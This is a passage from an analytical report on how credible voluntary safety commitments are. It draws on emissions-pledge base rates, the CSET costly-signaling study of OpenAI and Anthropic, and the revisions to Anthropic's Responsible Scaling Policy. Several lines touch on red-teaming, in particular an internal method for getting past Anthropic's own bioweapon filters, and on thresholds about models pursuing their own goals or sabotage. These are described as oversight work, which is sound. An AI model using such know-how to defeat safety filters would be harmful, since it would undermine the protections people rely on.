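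King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's institute could rely on a government regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down after the institute revealed its assessment. Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes and introduced a security programme with mandatory outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that the more effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. The poor results from the 1990s are therefore evidence about pledges without sanctions,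 and weaker evidence about commitments that a regulator can enforce.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Responsible Care set no common target, so nobody could calculate how many companies succeeded. Corporate climate pledges usually state how much a company will cut its emissions and by what year. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies around the world that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

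Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets before the final result was due. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose 2020 target did not appear in its financial statements that year. The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

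This study is less independent of the companies than King and Lenox's. Both the results and the emissions figures come from what companies told CDP, an organisation that collects corporate climate data. Jiang and colleagues checked the answers for consistency and found that companies that admitted failure had also reported smaller emissions cuts from measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. But this check would not catch a company that misreported both. The count is also generous, because a company that met one target and silently dropped another counts as having met its targets.

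Some companies replaced their dropped targets with more ambitious ones, so not every dropped target was a failure. For companies that had promised to cut total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could compare the dropped target with reported 2020 emissions, and 63% of these companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 202 would have failed. Adding the 88 admitted failures gives 290, or 28% of the sample, more than three times the share that admitted missing a target.

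Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. On average, companies that failed saw no significant fall in their share price, their environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage, and no rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. Announcing a target had improved both ratings and press coverage, so companies with no commitment to meeting a target also had good reason to announce one.

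The few penalties seem to have fallen on honest companies. The companies themselves had acknowledged all three failures that made the news. Over about 12 days around the coverage, the shares of Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company may do better by dropping a target than by admitting that it missed one.

Companies dropped their targets more often in countries that required them to publish environmental information (34%) than elsewhere (22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to abandon a target than to miss it, or that reports of success are less reliable where the law is lax. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, still disclosed a climate target in 2025,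 and that many of these targets are at risk.

### What base rate to use for AI

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a certain way, and an analyst can use it as a starting probability before looking at the details of a new case. The emissions study gives a base rate for pledges with a deadline and a publicly checkable result. About 60% were reportedly kept, 10% openly missed and 30% dropped. An analyst could apply these figures to a promise to publish a safety framework before a particular summit, but AI companies' own compliance rates, where they exist, are a better starting point.

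The figures don't carry over to the more important AI commitments. Companies measure emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit of AI safety. A promise to halt if a model becomes too dangerous has no date, and it may never be tested, or the company may decide that the condition has not been met. AI commitments also change much faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from its first version to version 3.4 in under three years, less time than the shortest emissions target in the study. A company that achieves 90% of a promised emissions cut has delivered most of the benefit, whereas a developer that protects nine models but lets thieves copy the weights of the tenth may have caused irreversible harm. Neither study reports separately on companies that had to give up a major product to keep their word, so neither provides a base rate for a promise to halt.

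Press coverage may make AI companies easier to hold to account than the 1,041 companies Jiang and colleagues studied. In that study, companies with more press coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often, though the coverage may not have caused the better results. The press watches a handful of AI developers far more closely than it watched most of those companies.

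Responsible Care's record suggests that an analyst should not assume, without further evidence, that a company that joins a voluntary programme with no sanctions is safer than one that stays out, or that it will improve faster. The record does not show how often members kept their promises.

In the emissions study, companies dropped targets more than three times as often as they admitted missing them, so an analyst who counts only acknowledged breaches will overlook most failures. Comparing old and new versions of a company's commitments is more likely to reveal them. Learning that a company in the study had dropped its target would have raised the estimated probability of failure from 28% to 63%. A dropped AI commitment deserves similar suspicion unless the company has replaced it with a stricter one.

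## Georgetown CSET's 2023 case studies of OpenAI and Anthropic

Experiments on costly signals have mostly used unnamed countries and invented sums. *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the theory behind them to two real decisions by AI developers. OpenAI had published a system card with its GPT-4 model, and Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released a similar one. The study argued that Anthropic's decision sent the clearer message. The comparison drew wide attention a month later because Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

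### A study mainly about governments

CSET asked how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions about AI and judge those of others. It was concerned that governments and companies racing to deploy more capable systems might misread one another and escalate a conflict by accident. After reviewing the scholarly literature, it adopted Quek's four mechanisms and sorted possible AI policies under each. For example, it classed votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands and licensing requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. The licensing example fits awkwardly because much of the direct cost falls on the companies that need licences, not on the government sending the signal.

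Two of the three case studies concern states. One covers the major powers' signals about military AI and autonomous weapons. The other covers the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", meaning AI designed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. CSET compared the present with the Cold War, when the United States benefited from a hotline to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Many more actors now send signals, and private companies, whose interests may differ from those of their home governments, lead much of the innovation. Foreign governments don't always distinguish these companies from their home governments. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

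The advice to policymakers is general. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that officials make costly signals part of a wider strategy and consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal an ability. It adds that officials can strengthen a signal by coordinating it with companies, and that they should rehearse signaling in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors. It also warns that openness can conflict with privacy and security. Daniels later applied these ideas to President Biden's executive order on AI in an op-ed, which CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises.

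The case studies do not provide a procedure for judging a company. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the authors were "primarily looking at government entities" and that it was still unclear how well companies' signals were working. The third case study, on large language models, uses two examples that the authors chose because both companies had gone beyond public statements. It is better read as an illustration of the theory than as a ranking.

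### Why the GPT-4 system card made little impression

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the model's system card, the company reported spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before the launch. The card and the work it described plausibly had drawbacks for OpenAI. Staff had to write the card, customers could read OpenAI's own account of the product's faults, and the model earned little during the work.

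Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received the GPT-4 system card well, but that it appeared to have been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed OpenAI's other actions, above all the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". The company saw no need for equally detailed safety testing or a similar document, presumably because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an older model that other OpenAI customers were already using.

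ChatGPT's success alarmed the large technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" to get products out faster. *Decoding Intentions* says this strongly resembled the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Critics also attacked OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety controls. The paper concludes that actions a company never intended as signals can drown out its deliberate signals.

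This argument is about how the audience reacted and leaves open how much the card revealed. Under Spence's condition, the card was informative if an uncommitted developer would have lost more by producing it than a committed one. That may have been true if honest testing would have turned up faults that the uncommitted developer preferred not to fix. In that case the card was informative even if hardly anyone outside the field noticed, much as the participants in Quek's games ignored a payment that was real evidence of resolve. "Decoding Intentions" also offers no survey or other measurement of what legislators or the public concluded from the card.

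ChatGPT's effect on competitors is weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions because, according to *Decoding Intentions*, the company did not expect it. The launch of GPT-4 is better evidence, since OpenAI had seen that effect by then. The company had asked forecasters how the timing of the release might affect racing among developers, and one option was to wait another six months. The GPT-4 system card does not make clear whether their answers changed the release date. A documented decision to wait because of the forecasts would have been much stronger evidence of restraint than the card.

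### Holding back Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had an early version of Claude in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) reports that Anthropic released Claude by invitation only in March 2023, in the same week as GPT-4. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than three months.

"Decoding Intentions" interprets Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a deliberate sacrifice. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. According to the paper, Anthropic gave up possible revenue to promote norms of responsible development across the industry, not to win the money back later through a larger market share.

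OpenAI had also held back a finished model, releasing GPT-4 seven months after its training ended in August 2022. Both companies therefore lost time, but only Anthropic let a competitor go first. A company that cares only about its own product has reason to spend months improving it, but much less reason to give up the chance to be first. CSET's reading is sound on this point, provided that Anthropic could have launched earlier and knew it might lose the lead.

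### What kind of cost the delay was

*Decoding Intentions* classified the delay as an installment cost, described there as a fixed cost that cannot be offset over time. By Quek's definition, an installment cost is also incurred later, whether or not the sender follows through.

Lost sales don't meet that last requirement, because a developer can stop losing them at any time by releasing its product earlier than it had resolved to. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has a finished chatbot and loses $1 million in sales for every month that it waits. If it waits the eight months it intended, it loses $8 million. If it gives up after three, it loses $3 million and starts earning. A true installment cost, such as a contract for outside inspections that Halden cannot cancel, would cost it the full $8 million either way.

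| Mechanism | Does the Claude delay fit? |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | No. Breaking off the delay would have brought in money, and Anthropic had made no public promise that it would have had to break. |
| Sunk cost | Only in hindsight. By March 2023 Anthropic could not recover the sales it had missed, but it had not paid for them at the outset. |
| Installment cost | Not for the missed sales, which would have ended with a release. It fits better for any lasting loss of market position. |
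| Reducible cost | No. Further restraint would not have returned any of the money. |

Most of the cost is more accurately called "forgone revenue." The delay also falls outside CSET's general definition of a costly signal, in which senders lose something if they back down, because Anthropic would have gained by backing down. Observers could still learn something from how long the delay lasted, since each month of waiting was a new decision to give up income. But the delay did not bind Anthropic afterwards. It showed only what the company had already done, whereas an installment cost would have given outsiders some reason to expect payments to continue.

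The lasting disadvantage of arriving second is the only part of Anthropic's loss that resembles an installment cost. Once millions of people were used to ChatGPT, Anthropic would have kept losing out because of its delay, whatever it did next. Probably no one at the company could have estimated that loss in advance, since OpenAI itself had expected little from ChatGPT. What a sender expects to lose is better evidence of its commitment than what it actually loses, and Anthropic's expectations in 2022 are not on record.

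### The dispute between Altman and Toner

Toner had joined OpenAI's controlling nonprofit board in 2021, while working at CSET. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Futurism, Altman met Toner to discuss the study, which seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, citing the same reporting, adds that Altman reprimanded Toner over the study, according to an email the Times had obtained, and tried to remove Toner from the board in the weeks before his own dismissal.

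The New Yorker's account goes further but depends on one unnamed source. As retold in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared notes, they found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone and saw the discussions as normal boardroom debate. On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed him. He returned four and a half days later, under pressure from Microsoft and from staff who threatened to leave, and Toner left the board.

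It is uncertain how much the study contributed. The directors had also been unable to agree on whom to add to the board, so removing Toner would have shifted the balance of power regardless of what she had written. In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, rejected the account of events given by Toner and another former director.

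Some of the coverage also misdescribed the study. The Decoder wrote that it accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling excitement about AI. The study said that OpenAI meant the launch to be inconspicuous, and it presented the consequences as an example of unintended signaling.

A director who publishes an assessment of her own company has a conflict of interest, which can make the assessment too kind, the usual worry, or too harsh. Toner and her co-authors criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor, so readers had little reason to suspect them of promoting OpenAI. Readers could still wonder whether a boardroom disagreement had influenced the wording, and nothing in the text could rule that out. Two of the three authors had no seat on the board, which reduces the concern, but readers cannot tell who wrote or softened which sentence.

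Directors also learn things they may not publish. The study uses the word "presumably" when explaining the lack of detailed testing before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the authors were reasoning from public information. An outsider could not know whether Toner had better information and had to leave it out. A director's criticism also does more damage than an academic's, because legislators and journalists may assume that it rests on inside knowledge, so the company has a stronger motive to suppress it. If the reporting is right, Altman responded by trying to remove Toner, and a director who saw that would think carefully before publishing anything similar.

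The crisis also tested another signal, the board's power to dismiss Altman. He had often cited this power as a reason for governments to trust OpenAI, and Murdick described it to Axios as a costly signal, adding that "we will find out whether that's relevant". The board used the power, but within a week employees and a major investor had helped to reverse the decision. The legal right to dismiss a chief executive turned out to be a much weaker check than it had seemed, though the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the board had acted over a specific dangerous model.

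### Why Anthropic waited

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own explanation on a podcast in 2026 of why Anthropic chose not to release an early Claude in 2022. According to NDTV, he said "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said in the interview that the choice had a clear business cost and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

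Amodei's account supports the CSET reading of both why Anthropic held back its chatbot and what it gave up by doing so, but he has the most to gain from being believed. He was speaking more than three years after the event, when a reputation for restraint had become valuable to Anthropic with customers, recruits and governments. His claim about what Anthropic gave up is easier to accept than his claim about motive, because ChatGPT's success showed that a market existed, and a company that had a comparable chatbot and didn't sell it missed at least some of that market. Whether Anthropic would have led the market is a guess, since a small company with no consumer business might have launched first and still lost to OpenAI or Google.

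Other motives would have produced the same delay. Anthropic was about a year old in 2022 and may have lacked the computing power or staff to serve millions of users. It may have thought the model made too many mistakes to sell, or feared that an embarrassing failure would put off investors. These are conjectures that no public document confirms, but the invitation-only release in March 2023 is as consistent with a shortage of capacity as with caution.

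The timing of Claude's release partly tests Anthropic's reason for delaying it. If Anthropic's only worry was starting a race, that reason disappeared in November 2022, when OpenAI started one. Anthropic still took more than three months to release Claude. It may have used the time for safety testing, or Claude may not have been ready, in which case some of the earlier delay would have happened anyway. Records from the time could help distinguish these explanations, such as meeting minutes showing that staff reported Claude was ready and managers decided to wait.

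The delay also may not have achieved anything. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Some observers believe, on thin evidence, that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude before ChatGPT came out and that this encouraged them to hurry. If they are right, Claude influenced competitors even though it was not on the market, but Anthropic could still have acted in good faith.

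The results that Rosenstock cites in favour of costly signals depend on the same parties dealing with each other repeatedly. The decision about Claude, however, could hardly be repeated. Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang", a brief period when Anthropic had a powerful model and the public had not seen anything like it. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether the company would make the same choice again.

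### Claude 3 and an unwritten understanding

In March 2024, five months after the CSET study, Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, competed directly with GPT-4. Some people who follow AI safety thought Anthropic had broken its word. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, had reported that Dario Amodei told him Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch.

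A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* divided the complaint into three parts: Amodei had made a commitment to Moskovitz, according to Moskovitz; senior staff had privately given people in AI safety the impression that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier, although nobody could produce quotations; and Claude 3 had either advanced the frontier meaningfully, or advanced it slightly while Anthropic marketed it as a large step. The participant did not think Anthropic had broken its deployment commitments.

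According to someone who asked Anthropic directly, the company said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out, and that it had no policy against releasing such models. "Noticeably" may not mean the same as "meaningfully", but a company that had felt bound by the understanding would probably have wanted to explain the difference.

It is harder to establish what Anthropic had promised. Some accounts of Amodei's conversation with Moskovitz describe a commitment, while others describe only an impression. Defenders of the company pointed out that it had never publicly said it would stay behind its competitors, and that it could hardly have raised billions of dollars on a plan to sell inferior products. Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from the impression and done little to correct it. If there was a promise, it was close to cheap talk, because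 a company faces almost no penalty for breaking a private assurance that nobody can quote.

The delay of Claude probably made the impression more believable. Patell and Guest note that a record of restraint makes later reassurances more credible. But in 2022 Anthropic had no widely used product and few customers to lose. By 2024 it was competing for large contracts, and the race it had said it feared was under way, so holding back could no longer prevent it. Anthropic could have made both decisions whether or not its values had changed.

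Anyone who concluded from the CSET study that Anthropic would keep its best models behind its competitors' would therefore have been wrong within half a year. A narrower prediction, that Anthropic might wait when it was ahead and believed waiting could slow a race, has not been tested again, but it resembles a later written commitment. In the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay as needed when it is in the lead, but only until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

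## Reading the text of published safety frameworks and their revisions

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead appears in one row of a table near the end of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It applies only if the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to catch up. Anthropic will then delay until it has a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it is well ahead. Anthropic decides whether each of these conditions is met. Describing this only as a promise to pause when ahead would greatly overstate the commitment.

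Safety frameworks are full of such qualifications. A reader can find most of them by asking seven questions about each commitment:

- Could an outsider tell whether a model has crossed the threshold?
- What must the company do once a model has crossed it?
- Who decides?
- Who can override that decision?
- What may the company stop doing if its competitors are less careful?
- Who can change the text, and how much notice must they give?
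- Who checks whether the company complied?

Anthropic's policy is good to practise on because the company has published every version. Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026.

### A threshold that can depend on a forecast

The threshold for AI that automates AI research matters most. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For the second condition, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the best sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Progress at double that rate would fit two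 years of gains into one, which is an 81-fold gain.

An outsider could not apply this test, even though it is numerical. There is no agreed unit for AI's overall abilities, and only Anthropic can see how much of its research its models do. The test also requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough to meet it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace, not on what it had seen current models do. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that the model itself had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment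 is about where the company's research is heading.

The difference affects whether Anthropic must commission an outside review. The policy requires one when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic could declare the threshold met while having no model that triggers the review. A summary table elsewhere in the policy does include a promise of outside review at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the table adds no plans of its own. Anthropic had already given an outside assessor access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

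Even when a threshold is numerical, a reader needs to check which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test, a limit that an outsider could verify. According to Gallagher, xAI then argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Who decides, who amends and who checks

How much a company must do often depends on the verb in its commitment. Anthropic "will" publish a risk report every three to six months, so missing a deadline would plainly breach the commitment. It "will work toward" comprehensive outside review and "aim to" minimise redactions, and it could fall well short of either without breaking its word. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain its existing protections but only "expects" to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry.

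The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and make the final decision on any related plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the reliance is heavy enough. It gives nobody a veto in ordinary cases, so a board that disagreed would have to rely on its general powers over the chief executive, which proved hard to use at OpenAI.

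The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

Outsiders and employees check parts of Anthropic's conduct. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outside reviewers of risk reports are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. They can also check redactions by comparing the public report with a fuller one. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete report. Anthropic now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the information is highly sensitive and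 the company is growing.

### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fall behind its models |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
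| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes protection against more kinds of insiders from the required security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; introduces the roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
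| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions; limits access to complete risk reports |

Anthropic keeps a public log of these changes and, for most versions, a marked-up copy, which is better than leaving outsiders to spot the differences. But the company's own descriptions, such as "minor", are no substitute for checking whether a change removed or weakened a requirement that was about to apply.

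Early versions of Anthropic's framework sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025. In May, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained the first change by saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and the second by saying that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk that ASL-3 addressed. These reasons may be sound, but Anthropic relaxed each rule around the time it would have started to matter.

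The timing was closer still in 2026. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, version 2.2 required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold. The timing probably makes the change look worse than it was, because Anthropic had already published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that covered much of the same ground, and its staff had been discussing a new kind of policy for a year.

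Clarifications can matter as much as deletions. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI systems doing research made up the difference and kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the pace, because 9-fold progress is two successive 3-fold gains. Anthropic explained in version 3.4 that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace had not increased. That choice is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before the policy's strictest duties apply.

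### What replaced the pause commitment

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI found that version 3.0 removed this language. Anthropic now recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

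The old commitment's exception grew over time. According to GovAI, version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

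Suppose Anthropic trains a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state, before Anthropic has the security to stop that state from stealing it. A careless competitor is three months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause or openly invoke the exception, but version 3.4 requires neither. The promise to delay when ahead doesn't apply, because a competitor will soon catch up. A second promise, to delay until Anthropic's safeguards match those of its competitors, applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, and the careless competitor hasn't. Anthropic would have to describe the risk in a report and justify going ahead. The current text therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

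Anthropic replaced the old rule with four things. Its recommendations for the industry keep many of its former standards as advice. These include security good enough to stop most thefts by states, which earlier versions of the policy required of Anthropic itself for its future models. The protections already in place remain a firm commitment. GovAI also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons and a passage on hacking from the policy without explanation.

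The second replacement, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding. Some are easy to meet, such as launching ambitious security research projects, which required the company only to start the projects and which it achieved within six weeks of version 3.0. Others are more demanding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method that could get past its own filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. It compared an automated system with the results of its reward programmes from April to September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. The deadline and the comparison make this goal easier to check than most clauses in the policy, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

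In risk reports, the third replacement, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The reports also help readers follow revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

Anthropic describes the fourth, outside review of these reports, as an experiment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded that the threshold for requiring such review would ideally be lower.

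### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Such an ambiguous result would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

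Karnofsky went further, arguing that the old rule encouraged Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the models against states in that time without pausing, possibly for years. He also argued that nobody knew enough to specify in advance when a lone pause would do more good than harm. In his view, such policies were meant to push companies to improve their safeguards and to try out rules that legislators could adopt later, and a voluntary pause had never been a core aim. He took Anthropic's work on filters against biological misuse as a sign that ambitious but achievable goals serve these purposes best.

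The policy had always allowed revision, and Anthropic calls it a "living document". Critics replied that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to abandon the principle of stopping if they weren't in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected evidence that people had good reason to think the commitment was firm. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the first version left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the text. He later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

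One employee, Drake Thomas, largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that he was among those who had shown poor judgement. He also confirmed that the policy had helped recruit people who worried about safety. But he thought the new version was better, and pointed out that no version had defined "commitment".

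Thomas's account of the timing makes the public notice look worse. Staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic issued version 2.2 with the commitment "not to train or deploy" still in its opening lines. Employees therefore had about a year's notice that the company was considering a different approach, while the public learned of the change on the day it took effect.

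Habryka, one of the critics, called Anthropic's old rule unworkable and thought the company was right to drop it, but held that it should still answer for breaking a promise. According to thezvi, public anger was supposed to enforce the commitment. In the terms of signaling theory, Anthropic had tied its hands and then accepted the penalty, which was evidently smaller than the harm it expected from keeping its word. The amendment clause was the weakest part of the policy from the beginning. Employees' assurances made the promise more believable but gave no one outside the company the power to stop a revision.

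GovAI's two analysts first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much danger it was adding. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the loss seemed smaller to them than to people who had relied on the promise.

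Their approval had limits. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own without adding reports or a roadmap. The new documents still depended mostly on Anthropic's account of itself. GovAI also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models. That is a strong objection, because competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

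Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost. The announcement was too recent to meet that test, and it covered only releases, whereas the old commitment had also covered training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and described the steps Anthropic had recently taken as voluntary.

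### A second, thinner document for the law

None of these revisions changed Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which California can enforce and which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, which carries no legal penalty for breaking or deleting a promise.

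The Midas Project considers this the most important failure it has found, even though it regards Anthropic's original policy as the strongest any leading developer had made. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and suggested that the law would make companies explain how they handle risks. Gallagher argues that if the most safety-conscious company responds to a binding law by minimising its commitments, the others will do the same.

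Anthropic says its voluntary policy covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important, as it defines them, so it deals with legal definitions elsewhere. A company also has a practical reason to keep two documents. If it could be fined for breaking any promise in its main policy, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. That would explain a cautious legal text, but not one without any binding safeguards, since Anthropic could have included the protections it already had in place and had promised to maintain.

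Gallagher proposes a remedy in which someone other than the companies writes the standards. An independent board, supervised by a federal regulator, sets American accounting rules, so no company writes the rules for its own audit. Until AI has something similar, readers need to check which document contains a given promise. Anthropic has also signed the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic therefore still has a conditional duty to stop under the Code, though the company is again the first to judge whether the condition is met.

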